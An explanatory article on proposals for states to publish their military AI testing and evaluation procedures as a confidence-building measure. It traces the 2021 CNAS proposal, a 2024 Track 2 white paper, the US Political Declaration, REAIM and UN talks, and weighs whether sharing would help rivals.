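# Sharing military AI testing and evaluation practices as a confidence-building measure

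## What would states share, and how would it lower the risk of war?

Sharing military AI testing practices is a proposed confidence-building measure in which states would publish how they test artificial intelligence before relying on it in weapons and command systems, but keep secret what those systems can do. Supporters hope a rival will feel less pressure to rush an untested system into service if it knows the other side's systems must pass real tests first. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons, proposed the idea in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. An international group of experts developed a fuller version in 2024, and some governments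 have made related promises in the non-binding, US-led Political Declaration on military AI, launched in 2023.

### Confidence-building measures and testing

A confidence-building measure (CBM) lowers the risk of unintended war. It might be a hotline, an invitation to observers, or an agreed rule for how ships behave when they meet. CBMs require less of states than arms control does, since arms control involves giving up weapons or certain uses of them. A well-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after talks that began in 1967. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies, gave them a way to communicate the presence of ships and submarines, and set up regular consultations, without requiring either navy to give up ships.

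Later measures have worked less consistently. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued, as Horowitz and Scharre concede. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) had already warned in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that Cold War measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

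Testing and evaluation is how a military finds out whether a system does its job, is safe to operate and is fit to field. Many documents call it TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. For a program that sorts the ships on a camera feed into warships and civilian vessels, testers would measure how often it mistakes a trawler for a patrol boat in clear weather, in fog, with a tired operator at the screen and with an enemy trying to fool the cameras. Certification follows, when an official declares that the program meets stated requirements for a defined use, such as open water in daylight with an operator confirming every identification. In a legal weapons review, government lawyers assess whether their forces could use the weapon in accordance with international law. They need the testers' data because it is hard to lawfully target ships with a weapon that confuses trawlers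 with patrol boats.

Machine learning makes testing harder to finish, because engineers retrain the software on new data and some systems keep learning after deployment. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers the test and evaluation of AI-enabled systems, warns that rapid configuration changes make it difficult to generalise from any particular test.

A state could publish what its tests of a particular system found, but the military may replace that version within months. Information about how the military tests its systems and who approves them goes out of date more slowly and reveals less. The 2021 proposal covers only this information about process.

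### From hurried tests to a crisis

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre worried about a "race to the bottom" on AI safety. They called fears of an AI arms race overblown and thought military spending on AI was fairly modest.

Two militaries that cannot see into each other's software may each suspect that the other will field a new system first. Testing takes time, and each fears that its rival will use that time to get ahead. If one side shortens its trials to deploy sooner, the other may shorten its own when it sees, or merely expects, the early deployment. This can happen without hostile intentions on either side, because each side rushes when it expects the other to. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two gunslingers, each of whom draws because he expects the other to.

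Both sides now have systems in service that may fail in conditions their trials did not cover. Rival forces already operate close together in places such as the South China Sea and the Black Sea, and drones have been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. If a system there fires when it should not, or crosses a border, the other government must decide quickly, and with little information, whether the system malfunctioned or followed an order. If it concludes that the act was ordered, it may respond with force.

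Chinese and European experts worked through a case like this between 2024 and 2025 in a Track 2 dialogue, where participants do not speak for their governments. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a maritime scenario in which an AI decision aid misidentified civilian vessels and the countries involved had no standard procedure for working out what had happened.

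The last link, from accident to retaliation, has some experimental support. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments on American national security experts. Respondents thought an accident that killed US troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. But they were less inclined to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. The respondents were Americans answering hypothetical questions, so the results may not apply to Chinese leaders or to a real crisis.

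It does agree with a tabletop exercise between American and Chinese experts, which a former senior US official described anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The players represented invented countries. In the scenario, an algorithm's error caused one side's weapon to hit a plane and kill the other side's pilot, and the players quickly realized that nobody would believe the explanation. The official thought a government could not hope to prove an accident unless it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency.

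The evidence that competition shortens testing was thinner in 2021, when Horowitz and Scharre relied mostly on analogies. Companies racing to market seem to have made accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots more likely, and competitive pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. They also cited Germany's spending on jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters in the Second World War, though that is an example of funding immature technology more than of skipping tests. But they acknowledged that militaries want weapons that work and that their bureaucracies have strong reasons to check.

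More direct evidence has since appeared in the United States. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and listed testing and evaluation, along with certification, among the "blockers" to eliminate. The memorandum gave a monthly board authority to waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves testers very little time. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX's headquarters that the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks".

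The Pentagon's independent test office had already lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congressional auditors found in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Because the office oversees weapons of every kind, its troubles are weaker evidence of an AI race than the memorandum is. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations exchanges in Geneva, also warned that the adoption of military AI is outpacing the testing needed to use it lawfully.

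Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, writes in a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that both countries fear falling behind, and that each often takes the other's new deployments as pressure to match or exceed them. Qi adds that both hope AI will shift the balance in their favour, not just preserve what they have. If Qi is right, better information about a rival's testing could reduce each country's fear of falling behind without ending its ambition to gain an advantage.

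### The 2021 proposal

In a single paragraph, the CNAS report proposes that countries publicly release details of how they test military AI, without revealing details of specific technical capabilities. A state could do this alone or with others. Horowitz and Scharre modeled the proposal on the US military's approach to legal weapons reviews, which it promotes as a norm without sharing the reviews of specific weapons. They expected this similarity to make American support easier to win. The main drawback they saw was that better testing could give an adversary better weapons, so they suggested that a state might share only high-level information about its bureaucratic procedures.

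The report presents all of its confidence-building measures as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and states that it is not advocating any of them in particular.

The report describes four measures on testing and safety, and transparency about test processes is the only one that requires a military to show outsiders how it works. National leaders could publicly stress that testing matters, which takes little effort and reveals nothing about procedure to a rival. States could promote international test standards, but a government can endorse a standard without showing whether its own military meets it. States could also share civilian research on AI safety, for which the report cites the American–Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975 as a precedent, but this would leave out the armed forces.

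Even if sharing testing practices worked completely, it would not prevent some accidents. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a well-tested autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something that a commander on the spot would not have wanted. They suggested other CBMs for that danger, such as agreed rules for encounters between autonomous craft. Their description of machines that cannot grasp broad instructions is now dated, since the leading models follow such instructions well, but it is still hard to predict what a system will do in a tense and unfamiliar situation.

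### Why publication might help

Most obviously, sharing testing practices can reassure a rival. A government that knows the other side puts every system through several stages of trial and approval can infer that no new system will be fielded suddenly, and can take the time to finish its own tests. The same knowledge could also help after an accident. If a state has for years published how it investigates faults and withdraws faulty systems, the other side can at least compare its claim that an algorithm failed with a known procedure. Both effects depend on each state believing what the other publishes.

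For openness about testing to calm a rival, the testing must also be thorough. Hegseth's memorandum and speech are a kind of process disclosure, since they made public how the Pentagon means to treat testing. A planner in Beijing who took them at face value would have more reason to hurry.

A second benefit would come from imitation, which needs much less trust. A military with little experience of testing AI could copy a useful published procedure even if it distrusts the country that wrote it. Horowitz and Scharre expected that the wish to learn from the American military might lead other countries to take part. Fewer faulty systems would then reach the contested areas, so there would be fewer accidents for anyone to misread.

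Publication could also strengthen the testers inside a state's own bureaucracy. Horowitz and Scharre make this point about public principles and statements on testing, which officials can cite when a programme manager wants to skip a step. It applies more strongly to published procedures, which are specific enough for someone to notice the omission. This could work even if nobody abroad read them. But it might easily fail in the United States, where the board that Hegseth created can waive any requirement that rests on departmental policy rather than statute, even if the requirement has been published.

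### The 2024 white paper

Horowitz and Scharre left open which details states would release. The fullest answer so far is a white paper from another Track 2 dialogue. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished it in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion and revision, according to CNAS's summary, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They wanted to find out whether people from different delegations could agree on principles for testing military AI. Earlier meetings had included academics and former officials with military, intelligence, legal and corporate backgrounds, some of them from Russia. INHR hosts the full paper.

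An earlier two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts had produced the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part in what appears to be the same line of talks. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been talking past each other about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon until both put their definitions on paper. The talks then turned to testing. The Americans hoped to finalise the proposed standards at a session in Thailand in May 2024. They met Pentagon officials before the session and planned to do so again afterwards. The paper commits no government to anything, but American officials, at least, knew about the work.

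The experts set out 22 practices. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a longer text, arranges them in three groups. It has no date or authors' names, but it lists the same 22 practices as the CNAS summary.

Ten practices concern design and development. Militaries should plan for testing from the start, use data from conditions as close as possible to real operations, and check whether human operators can supervise the system under those conditions. If a system contains generative AI, developers should set a maximum rate of critical errors and test whether the system stays within it. Testing should also produce the information lawyers need for a legal weapons review.

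Another five deal with deployment. The experts want militaries to test whole systems and their connections to older equipment, reassess hazards before moving a system to a new setting, and use "red teams" to attack the system's logic and find errors nobody anticipated. They single out systems that keep learning in the field, because these can drift into a state no one has tested.

The remaining seven practices, on standards, incidents and confidence-building, are the ones that concern relations between states. The experts recommend that governments share lessons with one another and consider which practices could go into a legally or politically binding instrument. Until states have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle and approach new systems with "caution, pause, and review". The practice closest to the 2021 proposal says that states should publicly release aspects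 of their testing processes. The longer text adds what they should consider releasing. For the ship-recognition program described earlier, the list would come to something like this:

- **Documentation standards:** the records that developers must keep, for instance on where the training images came from.
- **Policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled systems:** for instance, a rule that an operator confirms every identification.
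- **Criteria for test rigour and for mitigation in safety-critical components:** how much testing a part needs, given the harm its failure could do, and what safeguards it must have.
- **Criteria for the severity of possible accidents:** whether, for example, a false alarm ranks below an unintended border crossing.
- **Legal review standards and procedures:** who carries out the review, at what stage and on what evidence.
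- **Processes for integrating AI risk into overall risk:** how engineers trace a wrong identification through the ship's other systems and through the networks that connect it to other forces.

The list includes no test scores, error rates or known faults, so states would disclose only their processes. The wording is also mild enough that a government could publish a few pages of general policy and claim to have complied. States "should" release some aspects of their processes, but they need only "consider" the six items, and only where national security allows.

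Of the six, a rival would probably learn the most from the criteria for rigour, because two militaries may set different standards. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans were appalled and asked whether a one-in-four chance of an accident was good enough. He may have been joking, but published criteria would at least have shown whether he was serious. The criteria are also the closest of the six to the technical knowledge that Horowitz and Scharre thought a cautious state might withhold.

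The white paper goes further on accidents than the 2021 proposal did. The experts suggest standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". These might specify which events trigger an investigation, whether anyone from outside the country takes part, and how much the state discloses about the cause and the repair. That would move states closer to disclosing results, since an honest account of an accident reveals how a particular system failed. The former official did not expect China or the United States to let the other lead an inquiry into its own military. The narrower, practical aim was to give each a way to trust that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

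Chinese experts still disagree about how soon any of this could move into official channels. Qi, writing in 2026, suggests that the two countries could "perhaps" begin "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices" in the future. In the same volume from Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advises both governments to build on shared principles, such as human control of nuclear weapons, before rushing into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation.

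## What have governments agreed to share, and what have they published?

No government has signed an agreement devoted to sharing how it tests military AI. Many have endorsed non-binding texts that promise rigorous testing and some openness with other states, but the promised openness seldom covers testing. The United States has published more about its testing than China or Russia has, but since 2025 it has pulled back from the talks in which states might promise to share such information.

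### The Political Declaration

The United States announced the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the text paragraph by paragraph. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration. Chris Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army on the law of war.

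Under paragraph I, states should put the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" over a system's entire life. If the software keeps learning in service, they should also check that critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks explain that tests should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure become more serious. The rigor can therefore vary widely, because the Declaration covers payroll and promotion software as well as weapons. Under paragraph H, each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, which makes it easier to test. Testers can design trials for a program that identifies ships in open water by daylight, but they would struggle with one whose stated purpose was "maritime awareness".

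A state could do all this without telling another government anything. Paragraph F calls for transparency about methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but only to a state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks add that the paragraph is not meant to suggest or require that anyone outside a state's own defence establishment should be able to understand or audit these things.

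The Declaration mentions outsiders only at the end, in a list of commitments, where the endorsing states promise to make their support public and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". Testing is one of the measures, so a government that published its testing policy would be keeping this promise, but it could also claim to keep it by publishing a short document on staff training and nothing on tests. The Declaration sets no format or deadline for these releases, and Steene and Jenks do not discuss what would count as appropriate.

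A state could meet this commitment by describing its procedures while keeping its systems' capabilities secret, as in the 2021 proposal from Horowitz and Scharre. The proposal may have influenced the Declaration, since Horowitz worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon while officials were preparing it, but no influence is documented. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's paragraph on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and note how closely it matches NATO's, but they do not mention the proposal. The Declaration also has a different purpose from the proposal. It sets out good practice for any military and does not describe the release of information as a confidence-building measure.

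Support for the Declaration grew quickly at first, from 32 endorsing states by 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). The State Department held a two-day plenary meeting in March 2024. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin, 2024), a law firm's summary, reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended and that the Declaration had 54 endorsers by then. China and Russia had not endorsed it by then. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

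These groups gave officials a private place to compare practices. At a UN side event, covered in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the organisers promoted expert exchanges and sharing best practices as the Declaration's main practical benefits. But the work depended on American leadership, and the process "stopped" after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The endorsements still stand, but without meetings the endorsers have no regular occasion to ask one another what they have released.

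### The 2026 REAIM summit

Just Security suggested that the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, could take over some of the practical work that the Declaration's groups had left. The summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, is more specific than the Declaration about both testing and sharing, which it covers in separate chapters.

Paragraph 15 recommends that, at the national level, states promote robust testing, evaluation, verification and validation and write it into their policies, doctrines and procurement. It also recommends that, where appropriate, they certify systems against requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks, and limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it.

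Paragraph 23, which comes under the international level, covers voluntary confidence-building measures. States would share "appropriate information" on national policies, principles, governance structures and oversight arrangements. Where national security allows, they would also share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessment, but the list does not include test methods.

The omission may not matter much in practice, because a government could publish its testing policy as a "national policy", and an honest account of how its lawyers review a weapon would have to describe the test evidence they rely on. But a government that wanted to keep quiet about its testing could do everything in paragraph 23 without revealing anything about it. The 2024 white paper by the Track 2 experts had included criteria for test rigour among the things states should consider releasing, so the diplomats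 agreed to less on this point than the experts had recommended.

The summit text is bolder in another respect, because paragraph 23 also suggests that states explore visits or exchanges at "facilities or centres of excellence", where feasible. It does not mention test ranges, though a host could choose to include one. Watching a trial would show visitors something about how seriously the host takes testing that a policy document could not. The paragraph also encourages states to exchange lessons learned. However, incident reporting appears in paragraph 18, among the national tasks, so states would not have to tell each other about accidents.

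Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the text, but the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* lists Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the main signatories. Most of these countries are allies or close partners with little reason to fear a surprise deployment by one another. They can learn from each other's procedures, but paragraph 23 can do little to prevent a crisis between rivals while the largest rivals stay out.

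Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024. China declined, mainly because of the document's language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. The 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons, so that objection cannot explain why China stayed out again. Other delegations hesitated because they were unsure where relations between the United States and its European allies were heading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* gives a similar explanation and notes that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister,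 described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

### Talks at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, have introduced resolutions on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees these as a way to bring the summits' ideas to a wider audience. The first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI outside the debate on lethal autonomous weapons. The resulting report, A/80/78, appeared in June 2025.

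*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) summarises the report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Only 31 member states submitted views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. The summary lists 11 priorities for future talks, including one on transparency and confidence-building measures and another on capacity-building and the sharing of good practices. Testing is not a separate item. The secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged states to develop regional and subregional confidence-building measures suited to the characteristics of AI.

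In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the next resolution, 80/58, which arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China neither opposed it nor abstained. According to Just Security, American diplomats objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and US forces.

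At the Geneva talks of 15–17 June 2026, the organisers asked governments directly for what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), invited delegations to share "good practices in existing evaluation and testing procedures", including how they conduct tests and use them to judge reliability, legal compliance and robustness in operations. It also asked about the limits of testing and how militaries take those limits into account. Answering that question would go slightly beyond describing procedure, because a military that explained where its tests fall short would also reveal something about its systems.

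The session lasted 90 minutes and also had to cover design and development, so no country could have said much. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered non-binding measures, including information exchanges, and a binding ban on AI in targeting. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. Klare does not mention any state presenting its test procedures.

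The Netherlands and South Korea proposed another resolution in the autumn. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, as Uyen Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Governments will have another chance to answer the Geneva question on testing if the organisers keep it.

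In the final hours of a September 2026 session of separate UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed wording that would have required states to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays this account from a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. The wording did not mention disclosure, but it would have given other governments a reason to ask about testing, since a state can hardly show that a weapon is predictable without pointing to tests.

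The United States and China also agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither government has publicly listed the testing of military systems as a topic.

### What is already public

Governments have published a good deal about testing, mostly to instruct their own officials and contractors, without having made any international promise to do so. The documents differ in how much they reveal. For the ship-recognition program, a government could publish who tests it and who approves it (process), how accurate it must be (criteria), how testers simulate fog or a deceptive enemy (methods), or how often the program mistook a trawler for a patrol boat (results).

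The best-known American document is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, with listed exceptions, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must stay within limits of time and area that match their commander's intentions. The directive contains no numerical thresholds, so a Chinese reader would learn that the Pentagon requires realistic trials, but not what counts as passing one.

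That directive is now under revision. President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. The new version had not appeared by 27 September, according to Yu. Annual revision might keep the policy in step with the technology, but it would also make the directive less reassuring to rivals, who could not count on this year's safeguards lasting into the next.

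Other American publications disclose methods. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems explains how to plan and run trials. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's work on AI, has released frameworks for testing AI models, how people work with them, and whole systems. One of its programmes also publishes software for evaluating image-recognition models, which anyone can download and run, including engineers in a rival military.

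The United States may publish more. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI to White House officials, "for review prior to publication, where appropriate". The methods were to be at "appropriate classification levels", which suggests that some will stay secret. Any published methods would give outsiders more detail about testing than the Declaration or the summit text calls for, even though the United States boycotted the Geneva talks in the same month.

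The Pentagon's independent test office also publishes an annual report on how individual weapons programmes performed in trials, leaving sensitive findings for restricted versions. The office writes the report to help Congress oversee spending, and only part of it concerns AI. Still, it shows that a military can publish some shortcomings of named systems without disclosing everything it knows about them.

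Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It makes named officials responsible for AI, requires more senior approval for riskier projects, and requires teams to verify and validate systems throughout their lives. It mainly describes process, with some general criteria and no test results. Australia came closer to a confidence-building measure in 2019, when it wrote an account for other governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The account describes only process, explaining stage by stage how Australia controls weapons from design, through testing, to use.

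China and Russia do not appear to have published anything equivalent. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for safe, reliable and controllable technology, without explaining how the Chinese military tests for those qualities. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI in weapons in 2022, which Russian diplomats have referred to at the UN, but it deals more with principles and responsibilities than with trials. Either country may have detailed internal rules. But public documents do not show who in the Chinese military can stop a faulty system from entering service, information the United States has published about its own military in a few pages.

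Chinese specialists read American documents of this kind. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai compares Trump's memorandum with the Biden administration's approach, which relied more on civilian testing institutions and international norms. It concludes that the memorandum places assurance more firmly within national security contracts and military-intelligence systems. It also notes that annual reviews of Directive 3000.09 allow Washington to change its rules on human oversight.

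### Exchange among allies

Allies share far more with each other than they publish. In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States held a joint trial in England in which they swapped AI models and retrained them while drones were in the air. Partners in such a trial see each other's methods and results directly, including mistakes that would never appear in a public document. The three countries do this because they expect to fight together and need to know how far they can rely on each other's software.

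The British government announced the trial as a success, but a rival learns only that it took place. A planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the three countries were moving quickly, but couldn't tell whether they had also agreed on how reliable a model must be before they use it in combat. The allies could publish such a standard without releasing the models or the trial data.

Trump's memorandum adds another kind of closed exchange. It requires US intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American interests, including foreign "AI governance and policies", and directs the State Department to share the findings with allies as appropriate. The United States will therefore try to learn through intelligence some of what China and Russia have not published, and may tell its allies before the public finds out.

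## Would sharing help an adversary?

Sharing could help an adversary in two ways. The first is exposure, since a rival that reads about a system's test conditions, operating limits and known faults learns what the system can do and how to defeat it. The second is improvement of the rival's own weapons, which will work better once it learns how to test well, even if it finds out nothing about anyone else's.

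A state can limit what it reveals by leaving out details. It is harder to avoid helping an adversary improve its weapons, because the trials that stop a weapon from hitting bystanders also help it hit its targets. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this drawback of their own proposal in their CNAS report and point out that it grows as the measure succeeds. They regard rigorous testing as part of building an effective weapon, since it produces a better system even though it adds time to development.

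Each risk of sharing tends to come with a different benefit. If a rival copies a published procedure, it will have fewer accidents but also better weapons. A rival that reads the procedure only for reassurance gains no skill, but it may want details specific enough to expose the system. If the rival already tests as well as the sharing country, it has nothing to copy, so reassurance is the only reason left to share.

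The risk from revealing a system's weaknesses also fades as new versions replace the one that was tested, although a weakness can survive several versions if the training images stay the same. A rival keeps whatever it learns about testing, however, and can apply it to weapons the sharing country doesn't know about.

### What a rival learns at each level

Suppose a navy installs the ship-recognition program on its patrol ships and uses it to pick out targets. The table uses invented figures to show what a rival would learn from each level of disclosure.

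| What the navy discloses | What a rival learns about safety | What it learns about capability | What it learns about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval process:** which officials must agree, and after which trials | Someone checks the program before it goes to sea | Almost nothing | How to organise approval, but not how to run a trial |
| **Pass criteria:** for example, the program may mistake at most 1 in 1,000 civilian vessels for warships, in daylight and open water | How much error the navy tolerates | The minimum performance to expect, and a hint that the navy has not approved the program for use at night | What to measure and what score to aim for |
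| **Test methods and data:** the fog simulator, the decoys, the test images | Whether the trials resemble real conditions | Which sensors and enemy ships matter to the navy, and which tricks its testers never tried | Most of what it needs to build similar trials |
| **Results:** error rates and known failures | How often the program goes wrong | Where the program is weak, and so how to hide from it | Which conditions cause trouble, but not how to reproduce the tests |

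The navy exposes its weaknesses most when it publishes test results. If the program mistakes one warship in five for a trawler when visibility drops below two kilometres, an enemy captain will wait for fog. Publishing methods and data gives a rival the most help in improving its own program. The rival's engineers could build the same fog simulator, discover that their program has the same fault, and repair it. Their ships would then be less likely to fire on trawlers in fog, but also more likely to find the navy's patrol boats.

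Pass criteria can reveal more than the state sharing them intends. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that a state's voluntary reports may allow others to draw conclusions about what it left out. For example, if the pass criteria cover only daylight, a rival will wonder whether the system works at night.

Sharing test methods could help a rival improve its own AI systems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that developers can improve a model with the same techniques testers use to draw out its best performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A numerical test can also help a rival build a dangerous capability, because its engineers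 can see whether each change raises the score. The paper is about AI safety research rather than military trials, but a good test of target recognition would help a rival's engineers in the same way.

### Weighing accidents against better weapons

Sharing pays when the fall in expected harm from a rival's accidents exceeds the rise in expected harm from its more effective forces. Expected harm here means the chance of an event in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do to the country that shares. The comparison can be written as:

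(fall in the yearly chance of an accident × harm per accident) > (yearly chance of war × extra harm from the rival's better weapons)

The harm per accident has to include the risk that the accident starts a war. The chance of war on the right-hand side covers wars that would begin for other reasons.

The table below applies this to two imaginary rivals. One tests carelessly but is unlikely to go to war, while the other already tests fairly well and is more likely to fight. All the numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

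| | Careless rival, war unlikely | Careful rival, war more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious accident without sharing | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly chance with sharing | 2% | 1.5% |
| Harm per accident | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Fall in expected harm from accidents** | **20** | **5** |
| Yearly chance of war | 1% | 4% |
| Extra harm in war from better weapons | 500 | 300 |
| **Rise in expected harm from war** | **5** | **12** |
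| **Net effect of sharing** | **gain of 15** | **loss of 7** |

Sharing with the careless rival would no longer be worthwhile if the yearly chance of war rose above 4 per cent. The limit is about 1.7 per cent for the careful rival, which has fewer accidents for sharing to prevent.

These sums leave out the harm from exposing the program's weak points, which would be small if the navy described only its procedures. Suppose it also published results, and the careless rival's knowledge of those weak points would add 2,000 units of harm in a war. At a 1 per cent chance of war, that adds 20 units of expected harm a year and turns the gain of 15 into a loss of 5.

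They also leave out some benefits. If sharing calms the rival, the navy can spend longer on its own trials and will have fewer accidents. If war comes anyway, a rival whose software can tell trawlers from patrol boats should kill fewer fishermen.

The answer depends on three quantities that nobody has reliably estimated: how often military AI causes serious accidents between rivals, how much a published procedure changes what a foreign military does, and how much combat strength a military gains by testing its AI better. The survey experiments by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg recorded whether American experts thought an accident deserved retaliation, but did not measure the probability that an accident would start a war. On this question, Horowitz and Scharre say only that governments would have to weigh the danger of an adversary's better AI against the danger of its unsafe AI.

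Better testing may not even reduce accidents. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a risky technology, and find that "risk compensation" can weaken or reverse the benefit of making it safer. A government that trusts a system more may use it more boldly. If better testing halved the careless rival's chance of an accident on each patrol, but its navy then sent out three times as many patrols, its yearly chance of an accident would rise from 4 per cent to about 6 per cent.

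### What arms control and arms races suggest

Coe and Vaynman study a similar problem in arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and a second wants to be sure that it is not doing so. The first state must be open enough for the second to catch it cheating. But if it is too open, the second learns so much about the first's forces that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the first state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating, and often it cannot.

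Sharing test practices does not require a state to give up weapons, so a government that receives a false account loses less than one that disarms and then discovers that its rival did not. Still, the amount a state can safely share may be small. Coe and Vaynman expect openness to be most dangerous where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as what it reveals. Trials of a naval target-recognition system, for example, are likely to involve the navy's best sensors, its intelligence on enemy ships and its tactics.

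A state may also want to hide its weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because the Admiralty feared that foreigners would discover how low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". A military that has cut its test staff or waived its own rules could be reluctant to describe its testing for the same reason. A rival would learn from an honest description that the weapons may not work, even though it would reveal no technical secrets.

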